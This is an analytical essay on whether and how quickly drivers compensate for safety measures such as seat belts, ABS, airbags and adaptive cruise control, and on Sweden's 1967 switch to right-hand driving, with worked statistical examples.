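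Some of the non-wearers then solemnly promised to wear a belt from then on, and Janssen's team made some checks on whether they did. These drivers returned three times over the following year. Compared with a control group of non-wearers who had made no promise, they drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and stopped nearer to the obstacle. The share of their following gaps shorter than half a second rose from 5.5% at the first session to 13.4% at the last, while in the control group it rose to 6.7%.

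The higher speed was present in the first two repeat sessions but gone by the third, as was the difference in where drivers began to brake for the obstacle. A study that ended after a few months would have reported faster driving, while one that tested people only after a year would have missed it and found closer following. The drivers' habits did not all settle at the same time, and following distance may not have settled even by the end of the year, when testing stopped.

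Janssen also promised some of the regular wearers 800 guilders if they caused no damage for a year. They drove a little more steadily than the regular wearers who were offered no reward at the first two repeat sessions, but not at the third.

The drivers who had started wearing belts did not say that they felt safer, though they drove as if they did. This fits the simulator study of road width, in which people changed their speed without being able to say what was different. Other explanations are also possible, since Janssen's groups were small and the control drivers varied a good deal from test to test. Levelt agrees with Janssen that the results cannot be used to estimate crash risk. The results also come only from people who had chosen not to wear a belt and who tended to doubt that belts were worthwhile.

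### Did Newfoundland's drivers have enough time?

A law affects a much wider range of people. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, the proportion of drivers wearing them rose from 16% to 77%. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) compared drivers there before and after the law with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law and where belt use stayed the same. They found no sign of riskier driving. The only difference was that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on four-lane expressways relative to Nova Scotia's. They concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of what happens to deaths and injuries after such laws.

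Whether the observers waited long enough depends on what change they were looking for. A reaction to the feel of the belt, like the one Streff reported, would appear on the first day. Judging by Janssen's drivers, a tendency to follow other cars more closely might take most of a year to become obvious, so observations soon after the law would catch little of it.

Researchers in England waited longer, observing drivers eight to nine months after a belt law took effect and comparing them with drivers at the same time of year before it. Drivers took sharp bends more slowly. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads, but men did not, and following distances and speeds on four-lane roads did not change. With so many comparisons, a difference or two in either direction could easily be due to chance. Drivers can feel a belt every day, so eight months should be long enough for a large response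 to appear, and these results count against a response of that size.

A small response is another matter. Only 61% of Newfoundland's drivers were new to wearing a belt. If each of them drove 1.2 km/h faster, as in Janssen's first session, the average speed on the road would rise by only 0.73 km/h. Suppose that individual speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, which is an assumption for the sake of the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a control province for comparison, researchers would need

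n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 10² ÷ 0.73² ≈ 5,900

cars in each province before the law, and as many again after it. A longer wait would not help if the speed effect faded within a year, as it did among Janssen's drivers.

The Newfoundland results are therefore good reason to doubt that belts make people drive much more dangerously. They fit Evans's estimate that riskier driving offsets little, if any, of the benefit of compulsory belts.

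### Learning, trusting and taking more risk

Drivers have almost nothing to learn about using a seat belt, but they do have to learn how to use driver-assistance systems, and some researchers have followed people as they got used to one. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver chooses and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

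During this time, a driver learns how to operate the system and where its limits are. She also comes to trust it, meaning that she expects it to cope, and she may take more risk, for example by looking away from the road for longer. A questionnaire can measure trust, but trust is not a reliable sign of risk-taking. A driver may trust her ACC completely and still watch the road as carefully as ever, or look at her phone on the first day without trusting the system much.

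*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral project on adaptive cruise control (ACC), separates trust and acceptance from learning and from the driver's mental model of how the system works. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), applied this distinction on the road. Fifteen drivers who had never used ACC drove a test car with it ten times, and the researchers looked for the point at which each process levelled off. This design can show when learning and trust each level off, but dating a change in risk-taking would require measuring the driver's own safety margins, such as how long she looks away from the road.

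Trust depends on what the driver sees the system do. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had fifteen people use ACC in a simulator over ten days. For one group it always worked, for another it worked half the time, and for the last it never did. Trust rose in the group whose system always worked. On a real road, a good system may go for months without a serious failure, and each uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to trust it, so her trust could keep growing long after she has learned the controls. The scheme by Martens and Jenssen also puts trust after learning.

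Greater trust need not lead to worse driving, though. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues tested 26 drivers, including users and non-users of ACC, in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). The study found signs of harmful adaptation when the system failed. Drivers' reactions depended on how they understood the system, but trust had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. People who buy and use ACC may also differ from those who don't, and a single comparison cannot show when the users' behaviour changed.

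Some drivers use driver-assistance systems unsafely because they don't know the systems' limits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) notes that researchers knew more about the gaps in drivers' understanding of these systems than about how that understanding develops. As with ABS, these mistakes should become rarer as drivers gain experience, while any risk compensation should grow.

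Together, the two can mislead a short study badly. Suppose that ignorance initially raises a driver's crash risk by 10%, and that she learns with a τ of one month. Suppose also that she gradually pays less attention, which will eventually raise her risk by 10% as well, with a τ of six months. With t in months, and simply adding the two, her extra risk in per cent is

10e^(−t) + 10(1 − e^(−t/6))

In an invented example, a measure of drivers' risk falls from 10% on the first day to 4.2% after two months, then rises to 6.3% after six months and 8.6% after a year. A researcher who stopped at two months would report that drivers become safer with experience and would miss the later rise. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure knowledge, trust and attention separately until each stops changing. Studies of crash and insurance records follow drivers for years but cannot separate these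 three factors.

Of the studies that tracked what people actually did, hardly any can say when they stopped adjusting.

| Study | Measure | Follow-up | When behaviour settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen's computer task, uninformed group, in Levelt | Risk accepted per hour | 200 rounds after the change | Back at the old level after about 200 rounds |
| Streff | Go-kart lap times | Two sets of 15 laps in one session | Steady during the second set; no later test |
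| Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues | Reaction when ACC failed | One comparison of users and non-users | No settling observed |
| Kazi and colleagues | Trust in ACC | Ten days | No settling of risk-taking observed; trust rose if the system was reliable |
| Janssen, new belt wearers | Speed on a motorway | Three repeat tests in a year | Difference gone by the last test |
| Janssen, new belt wearers | Gaps under half a second | Three repeat tests in a year | No settling observed; more common at the last test than at the first |
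| Lund and Zador | Everyday driving in Newfoundland | Before and after the belt law | No riskier driving, so no settling to observe |

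## Changes over several years with anti-lock brakes and airbags

Researchers mostly have to use crash records to study what happens after the first year, and these show outcomes but not how drivers changed their behavior. ABS and airbags are useful to compare because drivers can feel ABS working but cannot feel an airbag until they crash.

Most researchers who used such records reported a single difference between cars with and without the device, which does not show how long any change in driving took, even if the records cover three or five years. The American comparisons of fatal crashes in cars with ABS come closest to measuring this delay because they cover an early and a later period in the life of the same cars.

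### The Munich taxis

In the early 1980s, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with and without ABS. Few cars had ABS at the time, and it had done well in tests. They wanted to test a prediction from Wilde's theory that if ABS does not change how much risk drivers accept, drivers should become less careful and accidents should not fall in the long run. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then measured acceleration and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

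Random assignment is rare in this field and very valuable, because people who pay extra for better brakes may be more careful than other drivers, or they may like to drive fast. In Munich, ABS was assigned at random, so drivers with and without it should have been equally careful to begin with.

Accounts of the result differ slightly. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, writes that cabs with and without ABS had the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, writes that drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents than drivers who covered the same distance in similar conditions without it. The cabs with ABS probably had slightly more accidents, but by a margin that chance could explain, which would make both accounts right. On either account, ABS did not bring the expected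 fall in accidents.

This doesn't prove that the drivers cancelled the whole benefit. Suppose that ABS should have cut taxi accidents by 10%. By the same calculation as for the driver and the insurer, the researchers would have needed

μ = 2.80² × 1.9 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,490

accidents in the group without ABS to have an 80% chance of detecting that cut. Few taxi companies have so many in three years. The number of accidents is also not the same as the amount of harm. According to Evans, the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it seemed to prevent, so the brakes may have reduced harm overall. The offset could have been complete for accidents and only partial for injuries.

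Aschenbrenner and his colleagues identified six ways drivers compensated for ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. But the researchers studied driving behaviour only after the three years of accident records had ended, so these observations can't show when drivers started to compensate.

The three-year result does limit how slow the response can have been, if the offset really was complete over the whole period. An average over three years includes the first months, when drivers had not yet adapted. In the teaching model, the average of f over the first T months is

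average f = F × [1 − d/T − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−(T−d)/τ))]

With the earlier values, a delay of three months and a τ of six, the bracket comes to 0.75 over 36 months. For f to average −1, it would have to settle at −1.33, which means cabs with ABS would end up more dangerous than cabs without it. If drivers adapted three times as fast, f would have to settle at only −1.09. So a complete offset over three years means drivers either adapted fast or eventually offset more than the benefit of ABS, unless ABS did little to make city taxis safer in the first place.

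Accident counts for each year could in principle distinguish these cases, but the differences would probably be too small to settle the matter. If ABS should have cut accidents by 10% and drivers responded slowly, the cabs with ABS would have had about 5% fewer accidents in the first year and 3% more in the third. Evans and Pfafferott each give one result for the whole period, which could hide such a change.

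### From taxi drivers to private drivers

A taxi driver covers a private driver's yearly distance in a few months. Suppose that she drives 75,000 kilometres a year and the private driver 25,000. If both learn about their brakes from hard stops, and these are equally common per kilometre, then

private driver's lag = taxi driver's lag × 75,000 ÷ 25,000

A response that takes a taxi driver six months would take a private driver eighteen, so three years of taxi records would correspond to nine years of private driving. City traffic probably also involves more hard stops per kilometre, which would make the difference larger.

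But part of the delay depends on calendar time. Both drivers have to wait for winter to learn how ABS works on ice, and being told about the brakes takes the same time for both. The multiplication therefore gives a rough upper estimate of how much longer the private driver takes, and applies mainly to what she learns from using the brake pedal.

The two drivers may also differ in how much they eventually compensate. A taxi driver who saves a minute on each trip can carry more passengers, so she has a reason to trade the added safety for speed every day. She may also not have to pay for repairs. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) cites a report by Smiley that taxi drivers with ABS also left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead. A private driver with less to gain might respond later and more weakly, or not at all.

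### The first two years of ABS on seven American models

A change at General Motors gave American researchers a fairly close substitute for assigning cars to drivers at random. The company made ABS standard on seven 1992 models, including the Chevrolet Cavalier and the Pontiac Sunbird, after not offering it on the 1991 versions. Buyers of the 1992 models therefore got ABS whether or not they wanted it.

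Evans compared the two model years using police records from 1992 and 1993. Because he did not know how far each car had travelled, he compared crashes on wet roads with crashes on dry ones. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry roads, and the cars without it had 1,219 and 4,865:

(579 ÷ 3,118) ÷ (1,219 ÷ 4,865) = 0.741

This ratio of 0.741 suggests that ABS cut the risk on wet roads by 26%, but part of the difference is unrelated to brakes. Nearly all the 1991 cars were on the road by January 1992, while dealers sold the 1992 cars gradually over the year. If January was wet, this exposure lag meant that the older cars had wet-road crashes that the newer ones could not have had yet. Evans corrected for the lag, and for the difference in the cars' age, by dividing 0.741 by the same ratio for all other 1991 and 1992 models, which was 0.902. The result is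 0.822, or about 18% less risk.

The reduction was smaller across five states combined. Evans made similar comparisons for other types of crash. For rear-end collisions, he used crashes with side damage as a proxy for how much people drove.

| Type of crash | Compared with | Difference with ABS (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet road | Dry road | 10% lower ± 3 |
| With a pedestrian | All other crashes | 22% lower ± 11 |
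| Car overturns | All other crashes | 39% higher ± 16 |
| Running into the car ahead, wet road | Side impacts | 32% lower ± 8 |
| Being struck from behind, wet road | Side impacts | 30% higher ± 14 |

The last two rows have a simple explanation without compensation. A car with ABS stops sooner on a wet road than the car behind it, which in 1992 usually had ordinary brakes. The overturned cars are harder to explain. Their drivers may have gone faster, or they may have steered sharply while braking, which turns a car with ABS but not one with locked wheels.

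Evans's method would miss any compensation that raised crashes by the same proportion on wet and dry roads. If drivers with ABS sped up everywhere and had 10% more crashes on both, the ratio between the two numbers would stay the same. His results show that ABS helped more on wet roads than on dry ones, but not whether drivers offset some of the benefit on both. He partly acknowledges this when he assumes, for simplicity, that ABS has no effect on dry roads.

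Insurance records avoid this problem, but their results differ. The Highway Loss Data Institute found no change in the frequency or cost of crashes for the same seven models. A Canadian analysis found 9% fewer claims with ABS but a 10% higher average claim, so the total cost was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.001). All of this evidence dates from when ABS was new to most of the drivers who had it.

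### Did the extra deaths fade?

The first results for fatal crashes came in 1997. *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, by Farmer, Lund and colleagues, compared the last model year of each car or van without ABS with the first in which it was standard, using only vehicles that had not changed in any other important way. People in the vehicles with ABS were significantly more likely to die, particularly in crashes that involved no other vehicle. The vehicles with ABS were somewhat less likely to be in crashes that killed people outside them.

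Farmer (2001), in *New evidence concerning fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, extended the comparison with crashes from 1996 to 1998, when a 1992 model was about four to seven years old. *Antilock braking system anomaly*, which links the excess to drinking drivers, summarizes Farmer as finding that the excess had become significantly smaller.

Cars with ABS looked better in the later years, which seems to be the opposite of what a theory of delayed compensation predicts. If drivers had slowly come to rely on ABS and taken more and more risk, these cars should have looked worse over time. Even if drivers had finished compensating before 1996, that would not explain why the excess then shrank.

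Of the several possible explanations, better hardware is unlikely to explain why the same old models got safer relative to their predecessors, because a 1992 Cavalier still had its 1992 brakes in 1998. Engineers may well have improved ABS during the 1990s, which could explain why newer models did well.

Drivers may have learned to use the brakes properly. That would fit the timing, and many owners in Williams and Wells's 1994 survey still meant to pump the pedal. Pumping explains the types of crash less well, because it lengthens stopping distances and should have led cars with ABS to hit more cars and pedestrians, but they hit fewer. Sharp steering in a panic is a better explanation, since it could send a car with working ABS off the road, and drivers might learn to avoid it. However, knowing about ABS does not seem to be enough. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents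 among older men and women in cars with ABS, even when they knew about it, and suggested that younger men may have a physical advantage in braking.

Compensation might also have worn off, as the extra speed did among Janssen's new belt wearers. If faster driving had caused the extra deaths, though, deaths among other road users would probably have risen too, unless the better brakes prevented more of those deaths than the speed caused. NHTSA checked for speeding by recording speeds and number plates on public roads. It found no sign that drivers had adapted to ABS, and it rejected adaptation as the cause of the extra single-vehicle crashes. However, a speed study would not have detected drivers who had become less attentive.

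Differences between buyers are a less likely explanation here than for optional equipment, because ABS was standard on the cars that Farmer studied. But if owners sell one car in six each year, only 40% of the cars are still with their first owner after five years. The cars therefore often had different drivers in 1996 to 1998 than in 1992, and some of the new drivers had never had ABS before. The age of the car overstates how long its driver had been using ABS, so a response that depends on the driver's own experience would look slower than it was. If drinking drivers were responsible for much of the excess, a modest change in who drove these cars could also have changed it a lot.

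Finally, some of the fading may be due to chance. Researchers are more likely to follow up surprising results, and a result that is surprising partly by chance will usually look less extreme in new data. The fall in the excess was statistically significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the first estimate may still have been too high.

Learning seems the most plausible of these explanations, though chance probably contributed. We can't be confident, because nobody measured the same drivers' braking, steering and speed over those years. The problem also did not disappear completely. In a long-term NHTSA evaluation reported by Automotive Fleet (2009), cars with ABS still ran off the road significantly more often, but avoiding pedestrians and other vehicles on wet roads made up for it, so ABS had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Overall crash rates were 6% lower for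 cars with ABS and 8% lower for light trucks with it. Because the evaluation combines many years, it can't show whether the extra run-off-road crashes were concentrated in the early ones.

### Who gets the safer car first

Peterson, Hoffer and Millner reported in 1995 that injury claims had gone up on car models after manufacturers added airbags. They took this as a sign that drivers with airbags were more aggressive. Winston and colleagues note that Hoffer himself, writing with Harless, later questioned whether the result came from including daily rental cars.

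The objection is strong because a change in the share of rental cars could noticeably raise average claims. Suppose that rental cars have twice as many injury claims per car as privately owned cars, and that they go from 5% to 15% of a model's cars in the year it gets airbags. Average claims then rise from 1.05 to 1.15 times the private rate, an increase of almost 10%, although nobody has changed how they drive. When the rental companies sell these cars a year or two later, the increase disappears. A researcher who followed the model over time could easily conclude that drivers had compensated for the airbag and then stopped.

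Cautious early buyers cause the opposite error. Suppose a device permanently cuts crashes by 20% for everybody, and the first people to buy it already crash 10% less than average. Their crash rate with the device is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the average, so it appears to cut crashes by 28%. As the device spreads to ordinary drivers, the apparent benefit falls to 20%. This decline looks like delayed compensation that cancels more than a quarter of the original benefit, even though no driver has compensated.

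It is unclear whether early buyers are usually more or less careful than other drivers. Hoy (2023) examines who buys a safety technology and how they drive with it, allowing people to differ in how much they dislike taking care and how much they would lose in an accident. A person who would lose a lot has reason to buy protection and drive carefully, but someone who dislikes taking care may want the protection because she crashes more often.

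Pfafferott describes a German survey that ranked 70 types of car by their accidents, adjusted for distance driven. Powerful, sporty cars with good brakes and handling were among those with the most accidents, and many weaker, less well-equipped cars were among those with the fewest. Pfafferott attributes this to drivers using up the safety margin by going faster. But people who already want to drive fast also buy sports cars, and a ranking of models cannot separate the two explanations.

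### Following 1,307 drivers in Washington State

Winston and colleagues tried to address this problem by studying individual drivers. They surveyed drivers in Washington State about their cars from 1992 to 1996 and matched the answers with state accident records. The final sample had 1,307 drivers and 6,234 yearly observations. During those years, 271 drivers moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with ABS. The researchers deliberately included about equal numbers of drivers who had and had not been in an accident, then weighted the data to match the state's mix of accidents.

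The study jointly estimated whether a driver had an airbag, had ABS, and had a collision, and whether anyone suffered an evident injury. Separating the effect of a device from the kind of person who buys it requires something that makes people more likely to buy the device but has no other connection with their accidents. The study used insurance discounts for the equipment and whether the driver had owned another car with it.

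Married drivers and those with some college education were more likely to have an airbag. Winston and colleagues found no evidence that young men or people with driving violations were especially likely to buy airbags or anti-lock brakes, and they concluded that the buyers were mostly safety-conscious. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as evidence that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

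The data do not support such a strong conclusion. Before weighting, the sample contained 614 accidents with property damage only, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a cut of about 69% to an increase of about 29%.

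How much compensation the 20% implies depends on what engineers had promised, and the paper gives two figures. It first says that NHTSA had expected early airbags to cut injuries by 20% and deaths by up to 40%. Later it compares the result with a predicted cut of as much as 40% in evident injuries or worse. Using Evans's formula:

- If the engineering effect is 20%, f = 20/20 − 1 = 0, and drivers have offset nothing.
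- If it is 40%, f = 20/40 − 1 = −0.5, and they have offset half.

The second figure gives a 95% range for f of about −1.7 to 0.7, which includes no offset, a complete offset and an offset larger than the airbag's benefit. Winston and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot reject partial or complete offsetting with any reasonable certainty, but they could not reject zero offsetting either.

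Their method also has a weakness. It assumes that having owned an earlier car with ABS affects a driver's accidents only by making her more likely to own ABS now. But if drivers learn to use ABS over the years, or gradually come to rely on it, earlier ownership also affects how they drive today. A driver on her second car with ABS may have finished adapting, while a driver on her first may have barely started. The assumption is therefore less believable the longer drivers take to adapt.

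Winston and colleagues estimated one effect for each device across all the years of use. They had yearly data on when drivers switched, so they could have compared the first year after a switch with the second and third. With so few injuries, though, the yearly estimates would have been too imprecise to be useful. They did test for differences between calendar years and found none, but calendar years are a poor substitute for time since adoption.

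### Racing drivers

Formula One drivers have much stronger reasons to compensate than motorists do. They know their cars extremely well, they can see straight away from their lap times what a risk has gained them, and they must go faster than everyone else to win. The OECD experts whom Pfafferott summarises list immediate feedback and extra motives such as thrill among the conditions that make people adapt. Riskier driving should therefore be most likely to cancel out the whole benefit of a safety improvement in Formula One.

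*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* tests this with the racing seasons from 1963 to 1973. Other things being equal, drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer. On average, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged, as Wilde's theory predicts.

The study also considers separately the chance that an accident kills the driver:

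chance of death = chance of an accident × chance of death in an accident

Suppose a racing driver has a 10% chance of an accident in a season, and one accident in five is fatal. Her chance of dying is 2%. If a stronger car makes only one accident in ten fatal, she can double her chance of an accident and still face the same 2% chance of dying. The estimated response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the share of accidents that are fatal. Evans found little sign of this response among ordinary drivers, perhaps because most of them never see an airbag open, while racing drivers see what happens to colleagues who crash in the same kind of car.

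However, Formula One is a small sport, and casualties are few even in a dangerous decade, so a count of deaths alone could miss a large change. Safer cars may also have changed which drivers were willing to race. The estimate covers eleven seasons together and does not show how long drivers took to respond to a safety change. They had practice laps before each race, so they could have responded within days. A motorist who saves two minutes on the way to work gets far less than a racing driver does for taking the same risk, so even a complete offset on the racetrack is weak evidence that motorists would ever fully offset the safety gains from their own cars.

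## The delayed response to accident rates, and Sweden's change to driving on the right

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis relies on drivers learning about other people's crashes. A racing driver hears about a colleague's crash the same day, but most motorists get this information slowly and vaguely. A change in a country's accident rate therefore takes time to affect how dangerous the roads seem, and people don't drive differently until it does. Sweden's overnight switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 is a well-known test of the idea, because the whole country noticed the change on the same morning.

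### Wilde's loop

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on only one thing, the target risk of the population. His account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) sets out the process as a loop:

1. Drivers have a target risk, which depends on what they expect to gain or lose by driving fast, driving carefully or driving a lot.
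2. They perceive a certain level of risk on the road and compare it with the target.
3. If the two differ, they decide to be more careful or less careful.
4. They act on that decision, as well as their skills allow.
5. Everything that drivers do in a year adds up to that year's accident rate.
6. After a delay, the accident rate changes how much risk the surviving drivers perceive, and the process starts again.

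In Wilde's theory, only a change in the target level of risk can permanently change the accident rate, because the target is the only part outside the feedback loop. In his thermostat comparison, a slow furnace makes the temperature swing, but the average over time stays where the owner set it.

Wilde expects drivers to estimate how much safer a new measure makes them and to adjust to that estimate, so they need not always wait for the accident figures. If their estimates are right on average, they compensate at once and the accident rate stays the same. Otherwise, the rate departs from its old level until feedback corrects them, so the delay in the loop matters only for the part of the change that drivers misjudge.

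### What a delay does to the loop

A simple equation shows how such a loop could behave, if we set aside the objection that drivers receive no clear signal of the accident rate:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − T)

Here x is the gap between perceived and target risk, T is the delay in years, and k is how strongly drivers respond. Drivers act on the gap as it was T years ago because they don't yet know today's gap. The equation is an illustration, and nobody has measured k or T for a country's drivers.

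The result depends on k multiplied by T. To find when the gap can close smoothly, try x = e^(−st), which shrinks steadily. Putting it into the equation gives

s·e^(−sT) = k

The left side is largest when s = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). A steady decline is therefore possible only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

Above that limit, people overshoot because they are still reacting to a gap they have already closed. They go from too careful to too reckless and back. The swings stop shrinking when a swing of constant size, x = cos(ωt), fits the equation. This requires ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so the second limit is kT = π/2, or about 1.57. Each full swing then takes 4T. If kT is larger still, every swing is bigger than the one before.

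With a delay of 1.5 years, the limits are k ≈ 0.25 and k ≈ 1.05 a year. The table shows a gap that opens suddenly and nobody reacts to for the first 1.5 years. A minus sign means people have overshot.

| Years since the gap opened | k = 0.2 | k = 0.6 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | −80% |
| 4.5 | 45% | −40% | −98% |
| 6 | 28% | −20% | 111% |
| 7.5 | 17% | 10% | 104% |
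| 9 | 10% | 13% | −148% |

In the middle column, drivers are well past the target after four and a half years, although a researcher who knew only the value after three years would think they had nearly finished adjusting.

The equation also gives the total effect of a measure before people have fully compensated for it. Suppose that the measure prevents 200 deaths a year at first, and that deaths move in proportion to the gap. Adding up the gap over all later years gives

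total deaths prevented = 200 ÷ k

This comes to 1,000 deaths for k = 0.2 and about 333 for k = 0.6. The result does not depend on the delay T, because a longer wait also leads to a larger overshoot. Even if Wilde is right that compensation is eventually complete, a safety measure can save many lives in the meantime.

Wilde's remark about the average holds in the first two columns but not in the third, where the swings keep growing. Real accident rates don't show growing swings, so if the loop exists at all, people must respond fairly weakly or hear about the accident rate fairly soon. Differences between drivers would also reduce the swings, since people who hear late would still be cautious when others had already become careless.

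The 1.5 years comes from Wilde's figure for Sweden, which measures how long the accident rate took to return to its trend, not T. In the model, the response begins only after T has passed, and at the fastest rate that avoids overshooting, closing 90% of the gap takes about 4.6T. If Sweden's drivers were nearly back to normal after 18 months and did not overshoot, T was at most about four months.

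### How long were Swedish drivers careful?

Sweden's two million vehicles switched to driving on the right at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967. Many people had expected a disaster. In Wilde's explanation, drivers took great care because the roads suddenly seemed more dangerous, and serious accidents fell sharply. The accident rate returned to its earlier trend once drivers found that they had overestimated the danger.

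In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968), Baldwin, an American road official writing within months of the change, reports two forecasts made beforehand. One was that accidents would jump and then slowly decline, and the other was that they would start at a moderate rate, rise slowly and then fall back to average. Neither was quite right for the first two months, when fatal accidents were far below the seasonal average and total accidents were about average. Injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds were more common than usual in the first few weeks.

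Accounts of how long the improvement lasted differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Account | What it measures | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| John Adams, *Risk and Freedom* (1985), as later writers cite it | Motor insurance claims, which fell by 40% | Over six weeks |
| Wilde, in an overview of his theory from 1998 | Traffic fatality rate | About a year and a half, to the earlier trend |
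| *Behavioural Adaptation and Road Safety* (2013), edited by Rudin-Brown and Jamson | Accident rate, after a large fall in deaths | Within two years |
| Wilde, in the ILO Encyclopaedia | Serious accidents in Sweden and Iceland | To the earlier trend, with no duration |

Retellings also mix up the figures. MoneyWeek's *3 September 1967* gives the same 40% fall in insurance claims but says they took two years to return to their previous level, which appears to be the figure for deaths.

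Six weeks for claims and eighteen months for deaths could both be right. Most claims are for minor damage, often at low speed in towns, while deaths depend much more on speed. Drivers might have stopped driving extra slowly in car parks by October but still have driven more slowly than before on country roads the next summer. The claims figure is also roughly compatible with Baldwin's finding that total accidents were about average, because a 40% drop that shrank steadily to nothing over six weeks would average only about 14% over the two months he covered.

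The difference between a year and a half and two years probably means little. If deaths fell by 40% and the shortfall then faded with a τ of six months, it would be down to 5% after about twelve months and 2% after eighteen, so the date of the "return" depends on how close to normal counts as a return. Sweden had about 110 road deaths a month, and chance alone would often move that number by ten, so nobody could tell from one month's deaths whether a 5% shortfall remained.

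The yearly totals don't settle the matter either. Popular Science gives 1,313 deaths for 1965 and 1,077 for 1967, a fall of 18%. But Swedes drove on the right for only the last 120 days of 1967. If deaths had continued at the 1965 rate until the change, 881 people would have died by then, leaving 196 for the rest of the year. That is 55% below the 432 expected at the 1965 rate, with no allowance for the season. Such a large fall is possible, but some of the improvement may well have come before September.

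Iceland changed sides on 26 May 1968, and Wilde says the same thing happened there. Its experience is weak evidence about timing, because the country had only about 200,000 people. At Sweden's death rate, about 33 people a year would have died on its roads. By the same calculation as for the driver and the insurer, detecting a 40% fall in deaths requires about 78 deaths in the "before" period. Sweden had that many in three weeks, but Iceland would have needed more than two years, and the effect should have been over by then. Serious accidents that kill nobody are more common and would show a change sooner. Even so, Iceland is much better evidence that people were careful for a while than it is for any particular duration.

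### Everything else that changed

Sweden also lowered its speed limits for the change in September 1967, so drivers' fear was not the only new factor. It cut the 50 km/h limit to 40, set a limit of 90 on motorways, and limited other roads to 60 for two days and then 70. By the end of October the authorities had raised the motorway limit to 100 and the general rural limit to 80, and had allowed local authorities to raise the 40 km/h limit.

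Lower speeds make crashes less deadly, so they could explain why deaths fell much more than accidents. But drivers slow down both to obey the law and out of fear, and Baldwin's accident figures are not enough to separate the two, though the timing helps a little. If insurance claims were back to normal after six weeks, that was by the middle of October, probably before most of the higher limits took effect. If deaths stayed low for a year or more, limits that lasted eight weeks can explain only the beginning of that period, unless the limits that replaced them were still stricter than drivers were used to.

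The authorities had announced that the length of the restrictions would depend on the accident record. When few people died, they let everybody drive faster. The accident rate therefore affected how people drove within two months, but through the government's decisions rather than drivers' sense of danger. Somebody looking only at speeds and deaths could easily mistake this for Wilde's loop.

Baldwin describes many other changes:

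- Drivers now had to give way to vehicles from the right instead of the left, and the authorities promised to apply the rule much more strictly than the old one.
- They could no longer cross a solid line to the right of a broken centre line.
- From January 1967, pedestrians had to obey traffic signals and use nearby crossings, and drivers had to yield to people crossing on green.
- Road builders had altered junctions all over the country, and Stockholm had more one-way streets, a new stretch of urban motorway and hardly any daytime parking in the centre.
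- Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped at busy pedestrian crossings in the first days.

Baldwin doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of changing sides in Stockholm. The preparations also affected the years used for comparison. After Parliament decided on the change in 1963, cities put off road work. In Stockholm, this postponed work, mainly new paving and traffic signals, made up 15 to 20% of the cost of the change. If the delays made roads more dangerous in 1965 and 1966 than they would otherwise have been, the accident trend before the change was too high for a fair comparison, and part of the later improvement came from overdue maintenance.

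As part of the information campaign, every household received a 32-page booklet, and a song about keeping to the right reached number five in the Swedish charts. People can forget what a campaign taught them, just as their fear can fade. *Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976*, a Swedish review of road safety measures, found that some groups of road users later knew the rules less well than they had just after the change. Accident rates may therefore have returned to normal partly because people forgot the rules, which is different from deciding to accept more risk.

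Driving on the right was also harder at first. The average driver slipped back to the left at least once, according to a survey for the government commission. Near the end of October, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the change. These mistakes should have caused more deaths, so whatever kept deaths down had to more than offset their effect. This makes it more plausible that people were being unusually careful, so Wilde's explanation for the first weeks is probably at least partly right.

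### Did Sweden become safer for good?

Most Swedish cars already had their steering wheel on the left. While traffic kept to the left, drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view past lorries when overtaking. After the change, they sat nearer the middle of the road and could see oncoming traffic. The change may therefore have made Sweden's roads safer immediately, even though they seemed more dangerous.

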